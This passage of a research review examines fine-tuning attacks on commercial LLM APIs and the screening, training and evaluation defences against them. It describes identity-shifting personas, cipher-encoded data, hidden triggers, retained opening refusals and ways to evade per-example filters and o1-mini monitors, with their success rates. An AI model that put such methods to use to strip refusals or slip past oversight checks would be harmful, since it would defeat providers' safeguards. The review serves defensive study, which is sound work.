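Filters have since caught more of this kind of data. In 2025, Kazdan and colleagues found that OpenAI's public filter flagged 90% of an openly harmful dataset. The rise from 21% to 90% doesn't measure progress, because the two figures come from different datasets. The same filter flagged only 60% of the HEx-PHI requests, all of which are harmful. OpenAI's service blocked Kazdan and colleagues' attempt to train GPT-4o on openly harmful data. OpenAI had also begun to block the 340 harmful examples that its checks on GPT-4 originally let through.

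The filter flagged about 10% of a harmless dataset but nothing in a file built from it that contained harmful examples written in a cipher.

### False alarms

That 10% came from HelpSteer, the public collection from which Kazdan and colleagues built their attack datasets. Adding a fixed opening phrase raised the flagged share to 12%, and adding the obedient persona with its own phrase raised it to 14%. The requests and answers were the same, so the added text must have caused the extra flags. A limit between 10% and 14% would separate the persona version from the original but would not work in general, because clean datasets differ from one another by more than four points.

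Kazdan and colleagues assumed that a provider would reject a file if the filter flagged more than 15% of it. All three versions would pass under that limit, but it is only a guess because OpenAI has not published its own.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes that AI agents inspect the data and the trained model together. It also tests OpenAI's filter on a range of attack datasets. The filter flagged nothing in most of them, and its highest flag rates were on two datasets built from HelpSteer. It flagged 10.75% of HelpSteer itself. Many of those flags are probably mistakes, since one flagged example was a musing on why people fear death. In the dataset that hid a few adversarial examples among ordinary ones, none of the flagged examples were adversarial.

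A provider could make even a weak filter effective by rejecting a file after a single flag. If a filter catches 17% of harmful requests and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one request in a file of ten about 84% of the time. But this rule would also reject almost every large file from an honest customer. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 1% of clean examples. The chance that it rejects a clean file of 1,000 is

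$$1-(1-0.01)^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

or more than 99.99%. To reject no more than one clean file in a hundred, the filter could wrongly flag only about one example in 100,000.

A provider can instead tolerate some flags, as OpenAI appears to do, judging by its error message. The clean file above would receive 10 flags on average, and with a limit of 25 it would be rejected less than once in 10,000 times. But an attacker could use the same allowance to include harmful examples, and ten were enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. A single limit would also affect customers unequally, because a file of 1,000 ordinary examples flagged at HelpSteer's rate would receive about 100 flags and fail every time.

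Developers' complaints suggest that false alarms are a practical problem. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a developer reports that OpenAI blocked a file even though its public filter had flagged none of the samples. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, another developer couldn't train on a file even after cleaning it with two versions of the public filter, while a third says OpenAI accepted examples that the public filter had flagged.

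Microsoft's customers have similar complaints. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, describes data that failed Microsoft's check for violence even after being cleaned with OpenAI's filter. Some of the data came from films and television. Ayala needed the 70 flagged lines to train a classifier, and Microsoft had already allowed Ayala's organisation to modify the content filters on its deployed models. Lin (2025), in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, reports that Microsoft's check mistook ordinary images for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, even in files it had accepted a month earlier.

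These anecdotes can't establish how often the checks go wrong, because customers whose files pass have no reason to post and nobody else can inspect the files. But the anecdotes point to a group of honest customers who will always be hard to serve. Anyone who trains a model to recognise harmful text needs examples of it.

Vague error messages make the problem worse. In *Fine tuning is almost impossible*, a developer describes submitting entries separately to find out which line had caused a rejection. An attacker could learn the filter's limits in the same way, so withholding the reason offers weak protection and wastes honest customers' time. Kazdan and colleagues note that OpenAI can restrict an account after repeated suspicious activity, which would probably deter this kind of probing better than withholding the reason.

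### Why judging examples singly cannot be enough

A more accurate filter would miss fewer attacks and raise fewer false alarms. But in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues argue that no filter can stop every attack if it checks each training example separately.

They argue that the harm can lie in a pattern across many examples. Each example could come from an honest customer, with an answer that the original model might well have written. If the examples in an attack file are individually indistinguishable from honest ones, a filter that checks one example at a time must flag both at the same rate. Making the filter stricter then blocks more honest customers for every attack it stops. The same reasoning applies to checks on single exchanges with the fine-tuned model.

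The argument assumes that the provider allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as requests to translate or classify it, and that the model's answers to similar questions naturally vary in wording or content. Both assumptions are realistic. A provider could ban all harmful text from requests, but it would lose customers such as online forum moderators.

Davies and colleagues tested two attacks of this kind on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, which accepted the training data. They also built two monitors by instructing another OpenAI model, o1-mini, to check each exchange for policy violations and for anything suspicious. The test used multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives and copyright violation.

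GPT-4o answered 98.4% of the 61 questions about explosives correctly after either attack when no monitor was running. With both monitors on, the rates were 96.7% and 82.0%, counting blocked answers as failures. For two older attacks that disguise harmful text, the monitors cut the rate from 62.3% to 16.4% and from 90.2% to 34.4%. Checking samples one by one therefore stops some hidden attacks, because a monitor can flag disguised text as unusual even when it can't decode it. But models trained on files with no harmful text still answered between 69% and 97% of the questions correctly with both monitors running.

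These results are limited because the tests used multiple-choice questions. Choosing one of four options conveys two bits of information, whereas written instructions for a crime contain thousands. Davies and colleagues outline an extension to free text but didn't test it, and they warn that it might make the model less capable. They also kept only questions on which several models agreed about the answer, so the tests don't show how the attacks would perform on harder material. They don't consider their method the most practical attack. The result matters even if few customers use the attack, because it rules out a perfect filter of this type.

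For most providers, ordinary and borderline data poses the same problem more immediately. Each of the 100 acceptable answers that weakened GPT-4's refusals could have appeared in an honest customer's file. But a model trained on such data answers harmful requests openly, so a monitor that reads its answers can still catch them.

A more capable screening model helps mainly with disguised text. Davies and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could decode the older attacks that o1-mini often missed. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) compares using a separate, trusted model as the monitor with asking the fine-tuned model to inspect its own inputs. The fine-tuned model can decode any cipher it has learned, but the attacker's data may have made it an unreliable monitor. Only the trusted model can screen data at upload, because the fine-tuned model does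 not exist yet.

### Judging the file as a whole

If the harm lies in a pattern across training examples, a provider can screen for it. The simplest check would count how many answers open with the same words and how many system prompts assign the same persona. This would easily detect the 2023 identity-shifting data, which repeats both the opening words and the persona.

Legitimate training files also repeat the same instructions across examples. Microsoft recommends putting the instructions that work best into every training example, and its sample file gives ten examples the same system prompt, which describes a sarcastic chatbot called Clippy. A useful check would have to distinguish a sarcastic persona from one that promises total obedience. A language model could probably do this, but the GPT-4 judge didn't flag the obedient persona in 2023 because it was instructed to look for policy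 violations.

An attacker could evade the check by varying the wording. But when Xie and colleagues made the identity statements in the 2023 data less alike, the attack on Llama 2 became much weaker. If this holds for other models, a check for repetition would push attackers towards weaker versions of the attack, though it would not help with ordinary data.

Anomaly detection, which looks for examples unlike the rest of the file, has done poorly at finding hidden data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack that plants examples in a shared training set to extract other contributors' data. The researchers ran three anomaly detectors on the requests, the answers and the two together. They set each one to flag about the same share of the data as they had planted, which a real provider wouldn't know. Most of the nine combinations still found none of the planted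 examples, because those examples read like ordinary, relevant training data. The attack wasn't designed to remove refusals, but it poses the same problem for a detector.

Identity-shifting data is hard to screen when every example has the same persona, because none stands out from the others. The provider would have to compare the file with other customers' files, which might conflict with promises to keep each customer's data separate.

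Searching for suspicious combinations of examples is also impractical. A file of 1,000 examples contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so even a test that wrongly flagged only one group in a million would raise about 166 false alarms on the groups of three. Davies and colleagues expect this kind of search to be hard in large files, and they showed that an attacker can make it harder by using a more diffuse pattern, which GPT-4o mini still learned with little loss of accuracy.

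### Predicting the effect from activations

A provider can run the examples through its model and examine the resulting activations instead of searching the text. The aim is to predict how the data would change the model, so this approach doesn't depend on any example looking harmful.

According to *Concept Influence* (2026), Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to identify training data that would give a model a particular persona. *Concept Influence* identifies such data more accurately by combining persona vectors with an estimate of how training on each example would change the model. Against fine-tuning attacks, this would help most when the data introduces a recognisable persona.

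Zhang and colleagues' method, DataShield, instead finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to complying with requests, then scores each training example by how far it would shift the model along that direction. They used these scores to rank the Dolly examples from riskiest to safest.

A version from July 2026 computes the scores from several models and reuses them for others. The method needs no answers from the model the customer will train, so a provider could score a file once and use the result for every model it offers. Zhang and colleagues find the relevant layers and directions using 110 harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake, as well as 100 safe and 100 unsafe reference answers.

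The scores are better suited to removing examples than to rejecting files. Even a safe file has a riskiest fifth, so a ranking alone can't show whether a file is dangerous. Removing that fifth can reduce the harm from ordinary data, but it also changes the data an honest customer paid to train on.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a way to test an entire training file at once. The researchers run the data through the original model, condense the resulting activations into one signature, and add that signature to the model's activations while it answers test questions. If the model begins to misbehave, training on the data would probably have a similar effect. A provider could get this early warning without paying for a training run.

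A single signature for a large file may miss a few harmful examples. If the signature is an average, each example in a file of a thousand contributes only a thousandth of it, but a few unusual examples can have a much larger influence on the trained model. Scoring examples separately avoids this problem but could miss a pattern that only appears across many of them, so a provider has reason to use both methods.

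The way a provider trains the model also affects the outcome, which limits any prediction from data alone. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) examines how far a persona learned on one topic spreads to others. If *p* is the share of answers that show the persona on the training topic and *q* the share on another topic, the two often follow the rule

$$\Phi^{-1}(q) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

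where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and *a* and *b* are constants estimated from trained models. For example, if *a* were −1 and *b* were 1, a persona that appeared in 50% of answers on the training topic would appear in 16% elsewhere, and one that appeared in 90% would appear in 61%. For an unsafe persona, *b* was larger when the researchers changed only early layers of the model than when they changed only later ones. A provider would therefore need to calibrate its predictions to its own training method, which it can do because it runs the training itself.

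Researchers outside the companies can only test these methods on open-weight models. Their results are good evidence that activations contain information text filters miss, but they don't show how many legitimate files a commercial service would reject. An attacker who knew about such a check could also use an open-weight model as a stand-in to try to design data that passes it.

Activations can also help after training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a change in behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. The researchers take a prompt that the model answers differently before and after training, run both answers through the original model, and subtract the average activations for one answer from those for the other. The difference gives a direction for the change, which they use to find those examples. They developed the method for training on pairs of preferred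 and rejected answers, so a provider would have to adapt it to ordinary fine-tuning files. If an honest customer's model failed a safety test, the provider could then tell the customer which examples to remove.

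## Protecting refusals during training and answering

If a damaging file passes screening, the provider can still protect refusals because it runs the training and generates the answers. It can add its own training examples, limit what the training changes, or control which answers reach the user. Several of these methods greatly reduce the effect of identity-shifting data, but most of the newest research tests them on openly harmful data, which filters already have the best chance of catching.

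### Adding safety examples

The simplest method is to mix safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a refusal, into every customer's file. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with three kinds of customer data. The table gives the harmfulness rate, with the number of safety examples in brackets:

| Customer's data | No safety examples | Fewest | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
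| 10 identity-shifting examples | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| Alpaca | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Ten safety examples undid most of the damage from ten identity-shifting examples, lowering the average score from 4.67 to 1.58. Since 13.0% of the answers scored 5, the rest must have averaged about 1.07, so nearly all of them were plain refusals. But the model still gave the worst kind of answer to 43 of the 330 requests, while the original model had given none.

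Providers seem to need more safety examples as the fine-tuning file grows. Ten safety examples made much less difference against 100 openly harmful examples. With Alpaca, 1,000 safety examples did no better than 250, and the harmfulness rate stayed far above the original model's 5.5%. Qi and colleagues expected mixing in safety examples to fall short because the original model had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and imitating a few refusals may not restore the same level of safety.

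### Tying refusals to a secret prompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, found a way to get more out of a few safety examples. They borrowed the idea of a hidden trigger from attackers, but in their method the provider holds the trigger, and it makes the model refuse harmful requests:

1. The provider generates a string of 150 random tokens and keeps it secret.
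2. It prepares 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm, and puts the string before the system prompt in each.
3. It adds these examples to the customer's file, leaves the customer's own examples unchanged, and trains on all of them together.
4. Once the model is in service, the provider puts the string before the system prompt of every request, whether harmful or not.

Only the safety examples contain the string, so the model learns to associate it with refusing. Harmful examples in the customer's file may even strengthen the association, since they show the model complying only when the string is absent.

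For their identity-shifting test, the researchers built 100 examples from Alpaca. They measured the share of 275 harmful requests that the models answered without a refusal phrase. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack raised this share from 3.27% to 89.45%, and the defence lowered it to 0.36%, or one request. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the attack raised it from 5.45% to 48.72%, and the defence lowered it to 4.7%.

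The list of refusal phrases includes the single word "illegal", so a helpful answer that uses the word in passing would count as a refusal. The researchers also used a GPT-4 judge to test the defence on 100 openly harmful examples. The defended Llama model averaged 1.22 out of 5, close to the original's 1.11. GPT-3.5 Turbo recovered less fully, averaging 1.73 compared with 1.25 originally.

The secret string accounts for much of the benefit. Against the openly harmful data, 11 plain safety examples left GPT-3.5 Turbo with an attack success rate of 60.00%, while 11 examples with the string left it at 14.91%. The string also has to be present when the model answers. Without it, the defended Llama model's attack success rate rose from 3.64% to 26.18%.

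Random tokens worked better than readable safety instructions of similar length, which gave rates above 7% on Llama. Random tokens are also harder to guess. A customer who knew the string could design training data to break its link with refusals, so a provider would be wise to generate a new string for each job.

The defence seems to reduce performance only slightly for an honest customer. Wang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 ordinary examples of either summarising chats or writing database queries, together with 55 safety examples containing the string. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.45 for summaries, compared with 0.48 without the defence, and 0.92 for queries, compared with 0.95. Before training, it had scored 0.26 and 0.16, so the customer would keep most of the improvement. *Safety at One Shot* nevertheless criticises the method for reducing performance on general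 tasks. After the identity-shifting attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 65.24% on a set of science questions with the defence and 68.23% without it. The original model had scored 82.49%, so the attack itself did much more damage than the defence.

### Limiting change to the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues, who argue that safety training acts mostly on the first few words of an answer, designed a training objective that protects those words. Ordinary fine-tuning makes each token of the customer's answer more likely. Their objective multiplies the strength of this push at the *t*-th token by a weight:

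$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

Here *r*ₜ is the probability the model in training gives to the customer's token, divided by the probability the original model gives it. The constant βₜ sets how strictly training keeps the model near the original at that position.

At the start, the two models are identical, so *r*ₜ is 1 and the weight is 1, as in ordinary training. As the model learns the customer's token, *r*ₜ grows and the weight shrinks. The value of βₜ is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was originally, its weight is about 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. The model can therefore learn most of the answer with little restriction, while its opening words soon stop changing.

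Identity-shifting data raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 79.5% with ordinary training and to 8.1% with the new objective. On Gemma-1.1-7B, the rates were 83.6% and 9.1%. All four figures are averages of three runs, and both models started at 0%. With the new objective, openly harmful examples raised the rate less, to 4.6% on Llama and 1.9% on Gemma.

Customers with ordinary tasks lost little performance in most tests. Llama scored 98.5 instead of 99.1 on database queries, even though those answers begin differently from a chat model's usual ones. The largest loss was in school mathematics, where Llama scored 37.4% instead of 41.7%. It had scored 25.5% before fine-tuning, so the customer would have lost about a quarter of the improvement. Gemma showed no such loss.

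### Adjusting the limit to the risk

A fixed limit restricts every customer equally, including those whose data is harmless. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, instead tighten the limit only when a batch of training examples looks risky. Their method repeats three steps throughout training. A separate model, called the critic, gives the batch a risk score *s* between 0 and 1. The score sets a weight β, and training then minimises

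$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}}+\beta\,L_{\text{drift}},\qquad \beta=0.1+0.8\,s$$

where *L*(task) is the usual penalty for not reproducing the customer's answers, and *L*(drift) measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original's. If the score is 0, the customer's answers get 90% of the weight. If it is 1, staying close to the original gets 90%.

The researchers built two critics. One uses the original model's activations for a request to predict whether the answer will be harmful. The other is a language model that grades the answers.

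They trained five open-weight models on 100 identity-shifting examples for 20 passes and measured the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, with and without a defence:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | First-words limit | Risk-based limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.4% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 19.7% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
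| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.3% | 20.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% |

Neither defence helped the two Qwen models much. The first-words limit had looked effective on Llama 2 and Gemma, so its results don't carry over to every model. The attack was also much weaker here than in the earlier study, which left less room for any defence to show an effect.

The risk-based limit worked far better against openly harmful data. Training on 300 harmful pairs from HEx-PHI, which also supplied the test requests, brought all five models to about 97% without the defence and to between 1.7% and 9.1% with it. A likely reason is that the critic measures harm. Identity-shifting examples set harmless tasks, so they may be scored as safe, leaving training almost unrestricted. That doesn't explain the good result on Llama-3.1-8B, though even a score of 0 leaves a weak pull towards the original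 model.

The mathematics results are weak evidence that the risk-based limit preserves the gains from fine-tuning. After training on school mathematics problems, all five models scored higher with the limit than without it. But training without the limit had made four of the five worse at mathematics than before, so any method that kept them close to the original would have helped. A fairer test would use a task where fine-tuning brings a large gain. The safety benefit also varied, and after the same training Phi-3.5-mini still had an attack success rate of 19% with the limit, compared with 29% without it.

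Both limits need the original model's probabilities during training. Keeping a second model loaded to supply them doubles peak memory. Goel and colleagues reduce this by computing the probabilities once and storing them, but they estimate that the probabilities for 300 long examples would take up about 74 gigabytes. At that rate, a file of 50,000 such examples would need about 12 terabytes, so this method is practical only for small files.

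### Hardening the model in advance

A provider could also make the model harder to damage before any customer trains it. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) combines two earlier methods for doing this. One disturbs the model's internal representations during safety training, and the other weakens the effect of harmful examples in later training. The provider hardens the model once, so it doesn't need to see customers' files or repeat the work for every job.

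Qi, Panda and colleagues hardened Llama-2-7B-Chat by training it to refuse even after a harmful answer had begun. When the researchers supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack succeeded 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0% before this training. The hardened model also lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on ordinary data, but fine-tuning on openly harmful data could still break its refusals.

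*From Shallow to Deep* (2026) has the best published result against identity-shifting data. It applies a form of reinforcement learning to Llama-2-7B-Chat and reports an attack success rate of 0.0% after identity-shifting training. The average success rate across three attacks (identity-shifting data, openly harmful examples, and harmful examples with a trigger) was 2.8%, lower than with the first-words limit. Llama 2 is an old, small model on which several other defences also did well, so a test on Qwen would be more informative.

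Hardening can wear off if the customer trains for long enough. Goel and colleagues tested Vaccine, one of the two methods that *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines, and found that after 20 passes over harmful data the attack success rate was between 86% and 89%. They had an interest in favoring their own method, but Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, also warn that hardening is fixed in advance and may fail against many training steps or a high learning rate.

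*Antibody* therefore adds a second defence during training. The provider first adjusts the model so that small weight changes can do little to make harmful answers more likely. During the customer's training, it then gives less weight to examples that appear harmful. This second step relies on harmful examples standing out, as they do in the mixed files that Nguyen and colleagues assume, but identity-shifting and borderline examples may not. The same doubt applies to the Bayesian data scheduler, described in the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), which weights each example by its estimated safety.

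Other recent papers also concentrate on harmful data:

- *Safety Anchor* (2026) mixes harmful examples with ordinary ones such as Alpaca. Its defence held for 50 passes over the data, while some earlier methods failed by the fifth.
- *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the internal features that produce refusals and tests this with ten harmful examples.
- *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) studies models that write code. As Zhao and colleagues had found with other models, recognition of harmful requests survived harmful training. The paper concludes that a defence must also protect the model's choice of response.

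This last conclusion is a reason to prefer methods that act directly on the model's answers.

### Controlling the answer

The provider can also leave the fine-tuned model as it is and intervene when it answers. Kazdan and colleagues let the original model write the first 15 tokens, usually about one sentence, and had the fine-tuned model continue from there. If the original model opens with a refusal, the fine-tuned model will often complete it. For comparison, they tested a filter, Llama Guard 3, which reads the whole answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. The table shows the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, in that order:

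| Training data | No defence | Original model's first words | Answer filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona and prefix | 73%, 49%, 69% | 14%, 17%, 21% | 11%, 11%, 9% |
| Prefix alone | 56%, 37%, 79% | 10%, 14%, 27% | 19%, 26%, 74% |
| Ordinary | 47%, 34%, 60% | 14%, 12%, 19% | 25%, 21%, 13% |
| Opening refusal kept | 56%, 35%, 66% | 48%, 29%, 60% | 47%, 31%, 37% |

Both defences worked well against the persona data, and the filter did slightly better. The filter was much less consistent on the other data, and it hardly affected Mistral after training on the prefix alone. The persona answers may have been easier to catch because they present the model as an obedient agent, but the experiment didn't test this.

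The last row is the main evidence against relying on the first words. This data leaves the opening refusal in place, so having the original model write the opening makes little difference, and the attack still succeeded 29% to 60% of the time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 51% under the same defence, so larger models gave no protection. The filter did little better except on Mistral, and Kazdan and colleagues suspect that the opening refusal causes it to miss the harmful text that follows. A provider should therefore check that its filter also catches such text.

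In early 2025, this data also raised the attack success rate on commercial services, from 8.6% to 57% on GPT-4o and from 1.3% to 72% on Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Anthropic both confirmed the vulnerability before publication. In the same study, GPT-4o's rate after persona training was only 1.3%, so OpenAI's safeguards at the time evidently worked much better against a known attack than against a new one.

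Openly harmful training data also defeated the first-words defence, with attack success rates of 72%, 77% and 84% on the three models. The defence needs to be combined with another, such as a filter on the training file.

How much this defense harms honest customers depends heavily on the task. A model that sorts invoices may answer with a single word, so the original model would write the entire answer and the customer's training would have no effect. A required format that begins in the first sentence could break for the same reason. The provider must also keep two models running for each customer.

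It could avoid much of this by using the original model only for requests that a filter marks as harmful. But OpenAI's public filter flagged only 60% of the HEx-PHI requests. If the flagged requests were otherwise typical, the persona attack on Llama would succeed about 0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 73% = 38% of the time, compared with 14% when the original model begins every answer.

### Comparing the methods

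| Method | What the provider must do | Cost to honest customers | Data in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples | Add refusals in proportion to the file | Small in the tasks tested | Harmful, identity-shifting, ordinary |
| Secret prompt | Add 11 to 55 examples, and 150 tokens to every request | About 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1 | Harmful, identity-shifting, ordinary |
| First-words limit | Change the training objective and keep the original model in memory | Usually under 2 points, at most 4.3 | Harmful, with and without a trigger; identity-shifting; ordinary |
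| Risk-based limit | The same, plus a critic | Unclear | Harmful, with and without a trigger; identity-shifting; ordinary |
| Original model's first words | Run two models for each customer | Severe for short or fixed-format answers | Harmful, identity-shifting, ordinary, opening refusal kept |
| Answer filter | Check every answer | Some legitimate answers blocked | The same |

The secret prompt is probably the easiest defense to adopt, because it needs no new training method and has worked on a commercial model. Researchers outside OpenAI could test both the secret prompt and plain safety examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo by adding the examples to their own fine-tuning files. They could test the two training limits only on open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, so a provider would have to repeat those tests on its own models.

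It would also have to repeat them for different kinds of customer. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) warns that a balance between safety and task performance that preserves refusals during training on code may not preserve them during training on mathematics. A provider that uses one setting for everyone could protect some customers' models and leave others vulnerable.

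An answer filter is a sensible second layer because it doesn't depend on how the refusals were lost. But it can fail on the same answers as the other defences, as it did when the opening refusal remained. A provider therefore can't estimate the combined protection by multiplying the separate failure rates, and should test the defences together.

None of these experiments used borderline data or the published form of jailbreak-tuning. However, both training limits were tested against a similar attack, which mixed harmful examples containing a trigger with refusals of the same kind of request without it. When the trigger was present in the test, ordinary training gave attack success rates above 90% on four of Goel and colleagues' five models. The first-words limit reduced these rates to between 21% and 46%, and the risk-based limit reduced them to between 4% and 18%. The harmful training examples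 were openly harmful, so there was harmful content for the critic to detect.

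## Testing the trained model before release

Defences applied during training work better on some models and kinds of data than on others, so a provider also has to check each finished model. This check is the provider's last chance to withhold a damaged model before the customer uses it. It only samples the model's behaviour, and the result depends heavily on the requests, prompts and settings the provider chooses.

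### What OpenAI and Microsoft do

Both companies run the evaluation automatically after training ends and before the customer can send requests. In an OpenAI job log published by Fraser and colleagues, training took about 42 minutes. The service then created the model, spent 13 minutes testing it against OpenAI's usage policies, and made it available.

OpenAI sets a separate pass threshold for each of its 13 categories. Most categories describe types of content, such as violence, hate and propaganda, and one, "illicit", covers instructions for illicit acts in general. A category this broad could hide a serious weakness, because fine-tuning weakens refusals unevenly. If fraud made up a tenth of the "illicit" requests, a model that helped with every fraud request and refused the rest would fail only 10% of the category. OpenAI hasn't published the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell whether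 such a model would pass.

Microsoft tests fine-tuned models with the same simulated conversations it uses for its base models. The tests measure the same four types of harm as its data screening, so neither covers fraud or malware.

When a model fails, both companies tell the customer which categories caused the failure, and Microsoft doesn't charge for the training. This is fair to an honest customer whose ordinary data weakened the model's refusals, but it also gives an attacker a free attempt and a hint about what to change. Microsoft logs only whether the model may be deployed, so it can't use the log to identify a customer whose models keep coming close to the limit.

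A fault in the test can also block a model. In *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, a developer posted a log showing that training succeeded but the job failed because the evaluation kept hitting an internal error. Other developers reported the same error with unrelated files. Blocking a model for this reason frustrates customers, but it is safer than releasing the model untested.

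OpenAI also keeps usable copies of the model from the last three passes over the training data. It doesn't disclose whether the evaluation covers all of them. The evaluation should cover each copy, since an earlier one may refuse less often than the final one.

These tests still matter while OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Model optimization*, existing customers can still train new models for some months, and fine-tuned models will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models.

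### Why a model can pass and still be unsafe

A simple refusal test puts harmful requests to the model without any special prompt. An attacker can choose a prompt that suits the training data, and the share of harmful answers may then be far higher:

| Model and training data | Ordinary test | Attacker's prompt | What the attacker's prompt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, book passages and then ordinary instructions | 3.5% | 80.8% | The start of an answer |
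| GPT-3.5 Turbo, hidden trigger | 4.2% | 63.3% | The trigger |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, identity-shifting data | 10% | 84% | The system prompt from the training file |
| GPT-4.1, opening refusal kept | 0.7% | 31.3% | The system prompt from the training file |

The studies used different requests and judges, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

Pelrine and colleagues found that supplying the first words of a harmful answer raised the number of harmful responses from a fine-tuned GPT-4 from about 18 to about 420 out of 520. The same prompt raised the original GPT-4's rate only from 0% to 0.8%, so it was not a strong attack by itself. The fine-tuned model still refused most plain requests, but it had largely lost the original model's ability to stop once a harmful answer had begun.

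Testing only with plain requests would also have given the wrong idea of what the two rounds of training did. After the first round, on book passages, the model answered 23.3% of plain requests harmfully. After the second, on ordinary instructions, the rate fell to 3.5%, so the second round appeared to make the model safer. But when testers supplied the start of an answer, the model was far more harmful after the second round than after the first.

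The stronger prompt needs a baseline, since it alone raised the untouched GPT-3.5's rate from 12.7% to 63.7%.

The hidden trigger comes from the 2023 study that introduced identity-shifting data. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that ended in three arbitrary words and to refuse those that didn't. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned model gave about 14 harmful answers to 330 requests. The original model gave about 6, and a difference that small could be chance. With the trigger, the fine-tuned model gave about 209. The jailbreak-tuning experiments found that a trigger can also make a model's harmful behaviour more severe.

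A provider cannot realistically guess a three-word trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences. But the attacker has to put the trigger in the training file, so the provider can look for it there.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* replicated the identity-shifting attack and showed that a persona prompt can work much like a trigger. The 2023 tests always included that prompt. In the replication, using an ordinary system prompt instead cut the attack success rate from 84% to 10%. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 0% even with the attacker's prompt. The tuned model could therefore pass or fail an ordinary test, depending on how strict the pass mark was.

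Some harmful behavior is too narrow for a general test to detect. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to spread false and hostile claims about Hillary Clinton, including in answers to neutral questions. A refusal test would be unlikely to include questions about her. The model scored 83.0% on MMLU, compared with 82.2% before fine-tuning, so a test of general ability did not reveal the problem either.

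### How much safety scores vary

Even with a well-chosen prompt, one measurement can mislead. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open-weight models, one from the Llama family and one from Mistral, and tested 150 checkpoints (copies saved during training). They trained each version five times with different random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and had a judge model decide whether it had complied.

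The largest gap between seeds, 0.73 versus 0.82, is about 40 of the 440 requests. With a pass mark of 0.78, one model would have passed and the other failed, even though both were trained on the same data with the same settings.

Scores also changed when the researchers tested the same model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One model responded to a racist request with a reprimand on one run and wrote the insults on another. The Llama models were on average more harmful at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped, so a researcher who trained only one model could have concluded the opposite. Temperature made no clear difference to the Mistral models.

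GPT-4o mini's scores also varied widely between seeds. On average, the fine-tuned versions complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original, which suggests that OpenAI had added safeguards. But one fine-tuned version wrote a death threat, which the researchers did not see the original do. A provider should therefore record how harmful the worst answers are as well as how many answers are unsafe.

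A pass mark is much less reliable when the provider tests few requests. Suppose a provider allows up to 5% harmful answers and tests 100 requests in a category. A model whose true rate is 7% would still pass about 29% of the time. If the attacker could submit three such models, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. With 1,000 requests, the chance of any one such model passing falls below 1%.

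A stricter pass mark is a poor substitute for more test requests, because it also blocks good models. If a good model had a 1% chance of failing each of 13 independent categories, it would fail at least one about 12% of the time.

Repeated runs solve a different problem. A model may answer a given request harmfully only occasionally. If it does so 10% of the time, five runs would miss the failure 59% of the time, and a provider would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Five runs, the number Fraser and colleagues used, can show that a score is unstable but can't rule out occasional failures. Since an attacker can keep trying, a provider should count a request as failed if any run produces a harmful answer.

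Outside assessors may need the provider's permission for this kind of testing. OpenAI flagged Fraser and colleagues' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten of the test requests. The team had to finish testing without those requests.

### Auditing agents

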